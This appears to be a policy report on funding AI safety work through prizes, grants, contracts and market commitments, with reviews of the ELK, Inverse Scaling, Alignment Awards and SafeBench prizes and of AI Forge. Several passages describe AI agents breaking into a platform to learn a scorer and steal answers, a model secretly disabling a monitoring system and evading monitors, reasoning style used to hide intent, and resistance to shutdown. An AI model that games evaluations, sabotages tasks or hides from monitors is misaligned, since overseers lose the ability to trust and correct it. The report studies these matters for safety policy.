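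This is more convincing than a made-up scenario, though the models could still have recognised some of the tests without saying so in writing. An agency would also need a large collection of real tasks, and most belong to companies that would rather not share them.

### Entrants that study the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which METR published in August, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked and, to a lesser extent, to steal the answers.

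Contest organisers usually concentrate on protecting the answers. If AI agents can enter, organisers also have to protect the scoring program. They could run it on a separate machine that the agents cannot reach, keep records that the agents cannot alter, and disqualify any entry that tries to tamper with the scoring, however well it does otherwise.

Keeping scoring details secret conflicts somewhat with fairness, because entrants need to know the scoring rule before they start. The organisers can publish what counts as success and how many points it earns, but keep the test cases and the scoring program's code secret.

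Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its own models as low instead of very low, because recent surprising incidents in cybersecurity evaluations made it less certain.

### Five goals and four tests

| Goal | Can the agency state success? | Can judges check it cheaply? | Is the score hard to fake? | Is it safe to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak resistance | Yes, for a list of forbidden requests | Mostly | Only with new attackers | Mostly |
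| Interpretability | For planted behaviour | For planted behaviour | Partly | Yes |
| Honesty | Yes | Only where judges know the truth | No | Yes |
| Oversight of more capable systems | Only for a substitute task | Only for a substitute task | No | Mostly |
| Preventing biological misuse | Roughly | No | Partly | No |

#### Jailbreak resistance

An agency can list the requests a model must refuse, recruit attackers and count how often they succeed. OpenAI scores its models by the attacker's budget, and a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt the budget allows.

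The number of attempts an attacker is allowed makes a large difference to whether a system holds out. On the related problem of prompt injection, OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks, up from 96.23 per cent for the model before it. If attempts were independent, Astra would have an 81 per cent chance of resisting 100 in a row, and the older model a 2 per cent chance. Astra's chance of resisting 1,000 in a row would be only 12 per cent. Attackers learn from their failures, so real attempts are not independent, and an agency should directly measure how often a system resists every attack at each budget of attempts.

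Fixed tests can also favour later entrants. OpenAI built its set of known jailbreaks by attacking its earlier models, and it warns that those models do badly on the set for that reason. Half of the prompts came from a second attacker that OpenAI had not used in training. A contest would need new attackers too, and a score for answering harmless questions.

#### Interpretability

A contest can score whether a method finds a behaviour deliberately trained into a model, but not yet how well the method explains a model in general. An explanation can be clear and persuasive but still wrong. For example, Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate that Mythos 5 internally represented some of its reckless actions as breaking the rules while it was taking them. This would be an important finding, but judges have no known correct answer to check it against.

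#### Honesty

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, calls its version of this problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the aim as getting a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the right answer. Judges can check whether a model has done this only if they also know the answer.

In ARC's standard example, people use a camera to watch a diamond. A thief may take the diamond and place a screen in front of the camera, showing the diamond still there. An honest AI that knows about the theft reports that the diamond is gone, while another AI reports whatever a person watching the video would believe. If the video misleads the judges on 10 of 1,000 questions, they will give the honest AI 990 points and the other AI 1,000.

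Even if the judges make no mistakes, an AI that tells the truth and one that tells people what they already believe would tie. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that training on correct answers rewards both equally, so it gives an AI no reason to prefer telling the truth. Organisers could stage some thefts and score the answers themselves, but an AI might learn to be honest only about the kinds of trick that people can stage. ARC asks entrants to assume that some tricks look nothing like those.

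#### Oversight of more capable systems

If a system understands its work better than the people checking it, they may unknowingly approve a bad result. Contest organisers have the same difficulty judging entries, so they need a substitute task in which they know what went wrong.

OpenAI has a test of this kind, in which it told Astra to complete an ordinary coding task while secretly completing a second one, such as disabling a monitoring system. A program checked whether the sabotage had worked, and a second AI model tried to detect it. When this monitor had access to all of Astra's reasoning and actions, Astra almost never succeeded undetected. It succeeded undetected much more often when monitors had access only to its written reasoning. But OpenAI had set the monitor with full access to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms, which a contest would have to penalise.

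Such a contest would be useful, and the organisers could run it much like a search for planted flaws, but it would test only sabotage that people had thought of and could recognise. The ranking might also go out of date quickly. In one test, OpenAI told its models to write their reasoning in a particular style, such as alternating capitals. Among reasoning texts of similar length, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time and the previous model 16.1 per cent. Being able to control how it writes its reasoning could help a later model hide its intentions from a monitor that had won a prize the year before.

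#### Preventing biological misuse

An agency could ask for a model that gives no meaningful help to somebody trying to make a biological weapon. Such a model is needed, since OpenAI treats the models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as having "High" capability in biological and chemical risk, a category in its own safety framework. But only a few experts could judge whether an answer was meaningful help, and nobody could responsibly confirm it by experiment.

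Publication is an even greater problem. A successful attack on the model would produce dangerous instructions, and the answer key might contain them too. Organisers could instead test whether the model withholds harmless secrets, as Singapore did with its hidden strings, but a model might be better or worse at withholding biological knowledge than a password. They could also admit only vetted entrants and publish only totals, but then unknown teams could not enter and outsiders could not check the results, so the contest would lose most of its advantages.

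Some related work does suit a contest, such as the pathogen detection in the Department of Homeland Security's biothreat prize.

### What private prizes have achieved

Private organisations have offered prizes for several of these goals since 2022. ARC ran one on honesty, and McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The AI Alignment Awards asked for ideas on two theoretical problems, and the Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition asked for new safety tests.

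| Prize | Money on offer | Entries | Money awarded | Largest prize awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK (2022) | $5,000 to $50,000 per winner | 197 | $274,000 | $20,000 |
| Inverse Scaling (2022) | $250,000 | 99 | $55,000 | $5,000 |
| AI Alignment Awards (2022–23) | Up to $100,000 | 118 | About $66,000 | $16,000 |
| SafeBench (2024–25) | $250,000 | Nearly 100 | $250,000 | $50,000 |

#### The ELK prize

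ARC found a way to judge entries even though nobody could test the goal directly. It published a list of counterexamples, which are situations where a training method would produce a dishonest model, and offered at least $5,000 for any method that handled all of them. A method could win without solving the problem, as long as ARC had to think of a new counterexample to defeat it.

One popular idea was to reward an AI when its answers helped a second AI with some task, on the theory that true answers are the most useful. In ARC's first counterexample, the AI could lie while passing useful information through its choice of words. Entrants who proposed only the basic idea received an honourable mention. Those who found a way to block this won a prize, because ARC then needed a more complicated counterexample, in which the AI hid information in its answers to questions that people could not check.

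The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found a counterexample to every main group of proposals in its ELK contest. *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody received the $50,000 ARC had offered for a new and sufficiently promising idea. The quality of the entries surprised ARC, but it had already considered most of the approaches. It also admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

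ARC later described a different open problem, on which it had written its own paper, as central to its approach to ELK, so the prize doesn't seem to have set the direction of ARC's research. Another stated purpose of the prize was to help people understand ELK well enough to contribute, and the number of entries suggests some success.

#### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize had the most objective test of the four. Each entrant submitted at least 300 questions, and the organisers ran them on models of different sizes, including private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by choosing questions that happened to confuse one company's public models.

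Entrants could still cheat easily by marking wrong answers as right, which would make larger models appear to do worse because they chose the correct answer more often. The organisers therefore had contractors answer a sample of at least 50 questions from each winning task. The contractors agreed with 98 to 100 per cent of the entrants' answers.

Eleven entries won third prizes. The organisers awarded no second prizes and did not award the $100,000 grand prize, because none of the tasks met the criteria for them. In particular, many entries had not shown convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world. A program could measure whether performance fell as model size increased, but people had to judge how important the failure was.

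Importance was also hard to predict. One winning task, which tested an early, artificial form of prompt injection, received $5,000, the same prize as a task about rounding numbers. Prompt injection is now one of the main security problems for AI agents.

Many of the other failures did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven tasks, performance improved again in sufficiently large models. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the decline on every task where larger models had done worse. The winning entries were still correct about the models the organisers had tested, but an agency that had based a policy on them would soon have had to change it.

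#### The AI Alignment Awards

*Announcing AI Alignment Awards* presented two problems, goal misgeneralisation and the shutdown problem. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an AI skilfully pursues the wrong goal in a new situation. The shutdown problem is how to design a capable AI that lets people turn it off. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, gave $75,000 to support the shutdown contest.

The AI Alignment Awards judges openly paid for partial ideas. In *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, the judge John Wentworth wrote that an entry that won $11,000 "isn't particularly promising" as a proposal but reflected an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. Another winner received $5,000 for an idea that Wentworth found new but barely developed.

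The largest prize, $16,000, went to Elliott Thornley for work on the shutdown problem. Thornley proved that, under certain conditions, the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try either to prevent people from pressing its off switch or to make them press it. Experts can check such a proof, but they may still disagree about whether its conditions would apply to a real AI system. Thornley also proposed a way to avoid the problem, which the judge Nate Soares called "a great start".

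One winning team had used language models to write 154 sets of test questions for other models. Among other things, the team found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. One of its four members, Ethan Perez, was an adviser to the contest, so the organisers divided the money among the other three. That was reasonable for a small private prize, but a government agency would need stricter rules and might have trouble finding independent judges in such a small field.

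#### SafeBench

SafeBench was the only one of the four to award all its money. The announcement, *$250k in Prizes*, offered three prizes of $50,000, leaving an average of $20,000 for each of the other five winners. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the panel's criteria included how clearly each entry assessed safety. The panel could always choose the best tests it received, whereas the organisers of the ELK and Inverse Scaling prizes also set an absolute standard for the top award.

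The SafeBench winners included Cybench, a Stanford team's test of hacking ability, and AgentDojo, a test of how well AI agents resist prompt injection. According to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins $50,000 prize in the SafeBench competition*, AgentDojo's developers had released it the year before, so they might well have built it without the prize.

AgentDojo became widely used, but some developers, including those of Meta SecAlign, still overestimated their defences. A prize can therefore produce a good test whose scores become misleading once developers optimise for it.

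### Can better contest design rescue a vague goal?

Supporters of prizes can reply that organisers do not need a perfect measure. A panel of experts can recognise good work that no program could score, staged prizes can pay for progress before anyone reaches the goal, and a narrow sub-problem may be measurable even if the whole goal is not. Delaney's proposal for a panel-judged alignment prize relies mainly on the first argument. The private prizes support all three to some extent.

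Panels are good at comparing entries, but judging an entry the most persuasive does not make it right. In a contest for essays on AI, for example, Open Philanthropy awarded one of its $50,000 first prizes to an argument that financial markets did not expect advanced AI within 30 years. This limitation is acceptable if the agency wants ideas, but much riskier if it plans to describe the winner as a safe system.

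Panels also need a lot of expert time. Durner, who took part in a red-teaming contest for one of OpenAI's open models, reports that judges from leading AI companies volunteered to assess more than 600 entries. An alignment prize that ran from 2017 to 2019 received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds. LessWrong, an online forum, lists the organisers' lack of time and the prize's lack of prestige as its main limitations. A government could afford to pay judges and would probably bring more prestige, so it might avoid both problems.

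Some evidence suggests that running a contest in stages helps. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, entrants received reviews and test results after the first round and could improve their entries for the second. The organisers awarded 4 prizes for the 50 entries in the first round and 7 for the 49 in the second. The numbers are small, and the second round may simply have attracted better teams.

Dividing a contest into stages works less well when the judges cannot tell whether an idea is a step towards the goal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid eight people a total of $70,000 for the first 30 ELK proposals, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, and judged later ones by a slightly different standard. Each winning proposal had forced ARC to find a harder counterexample, but it is unclear whether this brought the field closer to a solution. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast,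 the semifinal used the same kind of task as the final, so a team that did well was clearly making progress.

Contests on narrow sub-problems have the best record. The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize could measure whether larger models did worse, and experts could check Thornley's proofs. But narrowing a problem always leaves part of it out. A model that passes every test containing the word "not" may still ignore other instructions, and a proof about an idealised agent may not apply to a language model.

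An agency with a vague goal could therefore start with a panel-judged prize for good tests, as SafeBench did, and withhold part of the money until attackers and models that can detect testing have tried to fool the winning test. If one of the tests withstands these attempts, the agency could then offer a much larger prize for achieving the safety goal itself.

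## When is a prize better than a grant or a contract?

A prize is better when an agency can describe and check the result it wants but cannot tell who will achieve it or how. A grant suits research whose goal is still vague, and a contract suits work that a known supplier can already do. Agencies often combine them, as DARPA did in the AI Cyber Challenge.

### Why safety research may be underfunded

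Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid. Clancy and Moschini, in *Incentives for Innovation*, write that knowledge from research has both properties. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, follow the economist Kenneth Arrow in explaining that an inventor pays both to develop an idea and to make the product, while a rival who copies the idea pays only to make the product. Without some protection or reward, the inventor may therefore decide not to develop the idea.

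Companies may also underfund safety research because many of the people it protects are not their customers. Suppose a method for stopping AI models from helping to build weapons costs $10 million to develop. It is worth $3 million to each of five AI companies and $50 million to everyone else. No company would pay for it alone. The five could profitably share the cost, but each would prefer to let the other four pay.

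As Kraprayoon pointed out, companies already fix failures that would drive customers away. The case for public money is stronger when the harm falls on outsiders, or when a company could hide the problem from its customers.

### What the buyer has to know

Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) compares patents, prizes and research contracts. Gallini and Scotchmer credit Wright with the first formal analysis of how the choice among them should depend on what the government and the inventors each know.

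A patent requires the least knowledge from the government, because inventors choose their own projects and the market sets the value of the results. But the patent holder can charge a monopoly price, a serious drawback for a safety method that every developer ought to use. A prize avoids the monopoly price, but the sponsor has to know roughly what the result is worth. A contract requires the sponsor to know what the work should cost. *Prizes vs Patents*, an online survey of this literature, reports that none of the three gives the ideal result in Wright's basic model.

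Gallini and Scotchmer describe some simple cases in which one method is clearly best. If only one team can do the work, the sponsor should offer a prize equal to the result's value to society, since the team will then weigh costs and benefits as society would. If several teams could do it and the sponsor only needs to find the cheapest, it should hold an auction. If the sponsor also needs the winner to work quickly, it should combine fixed payments with prizes. It can offer several combinations and learn about the teams from their choices, since a team that expects to succeed might accept a smaller fixed payment in return for a larger prize.

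Even an ordinary grant is somewhat like a prize, because a researcher who took the money and did very little would find it harder to get the next grant.

Che, Iossa and Rey, in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation*, consider a sponsor that wants both a good idea and someone to implement it cheaply. Their best arrangement uses the contract for that work as part of the reward. The inventor gets an advantage in competing for the contract if the idea is valuable enough, and a disadvantage if it isn't. The sponsor can also add a cash prize. The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge had a similar outcome, since the Defense Department later bought the winning machine, though DARPA had not promised this.

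Entrants also have to trust the sponsor, who may be tempted to pay too little once the work is done. *Prizes vs Patents* traces this concern to Wright and Scotchmer. It applies when judging is subjective. XPRIZE, a non-profit that organises large prizes, changed the rules of one contest partway through, and many teams dropped out. Several of the remaining teams passed the published tests, but the judges awarded no grand prize.

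### What would seven teams spend on a $4 million prize?

A standard model of contests, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, works like a raffle in which every dollar a team spends buys one ticket. If a team spends *x*, its rivals spend *Y* in total and the prize is *V*, then:

*expected profit = V × x ÷ (x + Y) − x*

The team should keep spending until another dollar adds only one dollar to its expected winnings:

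*V × Y ÷ (x + Y)² = 1*

If there are *N* equal teams, they all spend the same amount, so *Y* is (*N* − 1)*x*. Substituting this gives:

*x = V × (N − 1) ÷ N²*

For the AI Cyber Challenge's first prize of $4 million and its seven finalists, *x* is $4 million × 6 ÷ 49, or about $490,000. The number of teams makes a large difference:

| Equal teams | Spending per team | Total spending | Expected profit per team |
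|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,000,000 | $2.0 million | $1,000,000 |
| 7 | $490,000 | $3.4 million | $82,000 |
| 42 | $93,000 | $3.9 million | $2,300 |

More entrants bring more ideas, but they also give each team less reason to invest. If the problem needs at least $500,000 of work, a $4 million prize with 42 equal teams might produce 42 inadequate entries, because each team can expect to win only about $95,000 on average. An agency can avoid this by holding a cheap qualifying round and admitting only a few teams to the expensive stage.

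The AI Cyber Challenge also had a second prize of $3 million and a third of $1.5 million. Under the usual extension of the model to several prizes, these would raise spending to about $890,000 per finalist. An agency would need a single prize of about $16.3 million to persuade seven teams to spend $2 million each. DARPA instead paid each finalist $2 million after the semifinal, or $14 million in total.

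The model leaves out fame and future business, which can matter more to teams than the prize. The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for a private crewed spaceflight, and 26 teams spent more than $100 million on it, while the model predicts total spending of less than $10 million. Supporters of prizes often use this example to show that a small prize can attract a lot of private money. AI safety prizes may attract much less, because the XPRIZE teams also hoped to enter a new industry, whereas safety research often has no paying customers, which is the main reason for subsidising it.

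### Risk, cash and duplicated work

A pure prize can select for wealth as well as ability. A team in the seven-way contest has a six-in-seven chance of losing the $490,000 it spends. Suppose the team has $1 million and considers halving its money just as bad as doubling it would be good. At the same spending and odds, the prize would have to be about $56 million before the team would want to enter, whereas a company with $1 billion would barely notice the loss.

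A team may also be willing to take the risk but have no money to spend. DARPA addressed this by paying about $21 million of the $29.5 million in prizes before the final, so the early prizes worked partly as grants.

Whether it is wasteful for seven teams to work on the same problem depends on how much their approaches differ. Suppose a solution is worth $10 million to the public and each team has a 20 per cent chance of finding one.

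| | Chance of a solution | Expected benefit | Teams' spending | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team | 20% | $2.0 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Seven teams whose chances are independent | 79% | $7.9 million | $3.4 million | $4.5 million |
| Seven teams that succeed or fail together | 20% | $2.0 million | $3.4 million | −$1.4 million |

A prize can lead several teams to work on the same problem. This duplication is useful when nobody knows the right method, since another team may succeed if one approach fails, but it is mostly wasteful when the method is well known. A prize also gives teams a reason to hide early results and failures from one another. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney suggests paying for partial results, and even for promising failures, if teams share what they found.

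### AI Forge

The main American alternative to a prize is AI Forge, a university research programme. DARPA and NSF launched it in June 2026 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has since become NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AI Forge carries out the 2025 AI Action Plan's recommendation for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness.

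DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for applicants, justifies the programme by saying that the military needs more reliable and secure AI than companies have an immediate commercial reason to build. This is plausible for agents that must handle both classified and unclassified data, but less so for secure sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can do, because any company that runs agents would want them.

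AI Forge is designed around what AI companies and universities can each supply. Companies have the largest models and the most computing power, and universities do basic research and train new researchers. In the launch announcement, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), programme manager Matthew Marge says that research needing the resources of both is difficult for either to pursue alone.

The guide sets out 15 challenges, five in each area. For interpretability, one challenge is to work out why an AI system failed after a long series of steps. For control, researchers might build models that recognise when a task is beyond their abilities and ask a person for help. For adversarial robustness, they might make models resistant to poisoned training data. Representatives of eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies helped choose the subjects at a workshop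 in January 2026.

AI Forge's 15 challenges are questions rather than targets. One is how to design tests that credibly predict an AI agent's performance, but it doesn't specify how accurate the predictions must be. DARPA could not have offered a prize for this without first choosing a standard of accuracy. Three of the challenges are about evaluation itself, so AI Forge might eventually produce the tests that a prize would need.

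#### How it chooses projects

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information from universities, describes awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects of up to a year, with several awards expected annually. GovSignals Network's *About AI Forge*, on the programme's website, gives a limit of $1.5 million for the first cycle, with computing costs listed separately. This limit is about three times what the contest model predicts a team would spend competing for a $4 million prize with seven entrants. A university that wins an award also doesn't risk its own money on the research.

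Riverside Research, a non-profit organisation, administers the programme. A university submits a five-page abstract on one challenge, and a Governing Council decides which teams may present at a Pitch Day. The council then selects the winners, and Riverside negotiates the contracts. After 12 months, the teams demonstrate their results to the council. The teams are expected to release their work under a permissive open-source licence, which should reduce the secrecy that prizes encourage.

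AI Forge is much less open than a prize contest. Only American universities and military academies can lead a project, and the lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident. ForAllSecure, the company that won in 2016, could join a university's team but could not apply on its own. Each institution may submit only one abstract per cycle, so two good research groups at the same university would have to compete to submit theirs.

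The companies' role also needs scrutiny. DARPA's *AI Forge* programme page says that taking part will let them help shape the "verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. They know the technology best, but they would be helping to design tests that their own products may later have to pass.

DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months, which is easier with grants than with a prize, where entrants rely on the rules staying the same. It has already revised them once, and GovSignals Network's *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine challenges for the second cycle and a fourth research area, AI assurance. Nearly 130 universities responded to the original request, but the website showed no active projects in August 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how well the arrangement works.

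### British grants and an American marketplace

The UK AI Security Institute also chose grants for its Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with about £15 million from public, private and charitable funders. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million, plus donated cloud computing. Unlike AI Forge, the project is open to researchers in other countries. It funds research on how to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. Grants suit this work because nobody can yet write a test that would identify a complete solution. ARIA plans to combine grants with prizes for its contest between agents, where results are easier to measure.

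Direct procurement makes more sense when a product already exists. IARPA opened its Solutions Marketplace in 2026, focusing especially on cybersecurity and AI security. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) explains that companies can submit products until July 2027 and that officials vet them in advance. An agency can then choose a product and move towards a contract without starting a new procurement, and one submission can lead to sales to several agencies. This should help a small company with a working tool, but it gives little support to one that still has to pay for research.

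Prizes could also test whether ordinary contracts have become too expensive. One proposal from 2026 would offer $150,000 for a piece of software that would normally cost $250,000, to see whether small teams using AI agents can build it for less. But under the contest model, if five equal teams entered, each could justify spending only $24,000, so the software would have to cost far less than $150,000 to build.

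### The 2026 case for much larger prizes

Several writers argued in 2026 that donors should put hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars into prizes for AI safety. Their main reason was a shortage of grantmakers. In 2025, three people at Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, evaluated more than $140 million in technical AI safety grants. Prizes would ease this shortage because they require fewer judgements about applicants than grants do.

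Much of the new money might come from people who became rich by building AI. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and one estimate put the total at about $38 billion. Delaney argues that such donors could reduce the conflict of interest by funding a prize with clear criteria and independent judges. That would limit their influence over who wins, but they could still influence which problems have prizes. The two Senate bills are a weak source of public money because neither appropriates any for prizes.

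One plan is to spend a few million dollars on preparation before committing billions. The funder would invite ideas for goals, ask experts how much each would be worth, and have lawyers and economists work out the terms. Private investors could then pay teams' costs in return for a share of any winnings. This might solve the cash problem, since an investor with stakes in many teams can tolerate most of them losing. But in the seven-team example, the expected profit is about 17 per cent of what a team spends, which is low for such a risky investment. A more modest suggestion is a permanent set of bounties, worth $50,000 to $500,000 each, for results such as reproducing a paper's central claim.

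Delaney is more selective, and thinks a prize works best when the winner is hard to predict, the solution is easy to check and publicity would help. Hardware for verifying how people use AI chips comes closest to meeting these conditions. AI control is a harder case, but entrants might compete to build a weak model that reliably catches a stronger one misbehaving, within a fixed computing budget. Some interpretability problems are also suitable. For example, the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 to people who could find the hidden trigger in a model with a backdoor. The danger is that the field moves on, leaving a prize for an outdated method.

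Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize. A panel of researchers with varied views could instead award billions of dollars if they agreed that somebody had solved the problem. But Delaney expects progress to come in many small steps, which a single prize at the end would reward poorly. Prizes are also a poor fit for policy research, because judging a policy idea can be harder than coming up with one.

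#### Replies to the proposals

One reader asked which problems a large prize would suit. Many alignment problems have no reliable measure of success, and AI systems may soon be able to work on the rest without a prize. A supporter replied that prizes suit clear goals that nobody yet knows how to reach, whereas AI does best on problems where it can measure each small improvement. The supporter's main example was formal verification, though a company with a strong AI model might now win such a prize very quickly.

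Delaney suggests that a donor whose investments are growing quickly should pay prizes later instead of grants now, and could give away more than twice as much by waiting. A commenter pointed out that this works only if the donor expects higher returns than the entrants do. If both expect to double their money in a year, a £2 million prize next year is worth the same to an entrant as £1 million today. If the entrant expects to earn only 10 per cent, the prize is worth about £1.8 million today, so the donor gains by waiting.

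A third response was to avoid defining the goal. Under this plan, ten successive juries would judge each year's work, starting with 2027, and reward whoever had done most that year to make things go well. At $10 million per decision, ten juries for each of ten years would cost $1 billion. Later juries would have more hindsight, but researchers would have to guess what strangers would value up to ten years later.

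### Advance market commitments for security hardware

An advance market commitment rewards a supplier for producing something in quantity, whereas a prize might pay for a single prototype. In the best-known example, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poorer countries. Manufacturers that joined received a share of the subsidy in return for supplying the vaccines at no more than $3.50 a dose. *Prizes vs Patents* cites a review by economists that credits the programme with immunising more than 150 million children and saving an estimated 700,000 lives.

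The economists also warned that nobody knows what would have happened without the commitment. The vaccines were already in late development, so the case is better evidence that such a commitment can increase production than that it can lead to an invention.

Delaney proposes a similar promise for devices that would make data centres "inference-only", meaning that they could run trained AI models but not train new ones. The group AI Futures Project has argued for fitting such devices to existing data centres. To see how the promise might work, suppose a government undertakes to buy 10,000 devices at $5,000 each if they pass its tests. A company would have to spend $20 million on development, and then $2,000 to make each device. It would earn $3,000 on each one, or $30 million in total. If *p* is its chance of passing the tests, the project is worthwhile on average when:

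*p × $30 million > $20 million*

The company therefore needs a better than 67 per cent chance of success. If the government paid half of the development cost in advance, a 33 per cent chance would be enough. Both figures assume that only one company succeeds. If two succeeded and shared the order equally, each would earn only $15 million, so the government would need to say in advance how it would divide the order.

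The promise also has to be legally binding, because a company that expected the government to break it would never start. Once the company had spent its $20 million, it would be better off selling the devices for $2,100 than not selling them at all, so the government could offer only that much.

Writing the standard would be difficult but probably possible. The government might require that a data centre keep 90 per cent of its normal speed when running models, and that skilled attackers with physical access fail to restart training within a month. As with other defences, passing the test would show only that those attackers had failed.

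A bigger difference from vaccines is that parents wanted the vaccine for their children, whereas few data-centre owners would want a device that limits how they use their own chips. If the government bought 10,000 devices, they could sit unused in a warehouse, so it would also need a law, an international agreement or a payment to get owners to install them. Other security hardware, such as equipment that makes a model harder to steal, would protect the owner and should be easier to sell.

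### Matching the money to the problem

In the table below, a goal is clear if the agency can write a test in advance that entrants could not easily cheat on. A route is known if experts broadly agree on how to reach the goal, and a buyer exists if somebody would pay for the result without a subsidy. These answers can change. For example, AI Forge might turn a vague question about robustness into a good test, and a prize could then replace the grants.

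| Clear goal? | Known route? | Existing buyer? | Suitable funding | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary purchase | A working tool that detects poisoned training data |
| Yes | Yes | No | Advance market commitment, or a contract if only one supplier is capable | Inference-only devices, once somebody has built a prototype |
| Yes | No | Yes | Prize with a follow-on purchase | An email assistant that attackers can rarely fool |
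| Yes | No | No | Staged prizes, with some money in advance | A method for finding behaviour that organisers have hidden in a model |
| No | Yes | Yes | Contract that pays for time | Red teaming of a system the agency already uses |
| No | Yes | No | Grant for an agreed plan of work | Upkeep of a public collection of attacks |
| No | No | Yes | Research grants, with the buyer helping to choose projects | Explaining why a military AI agent failed |
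| No | No | No | Open research grants | Getting a model to report honestly what it knows |
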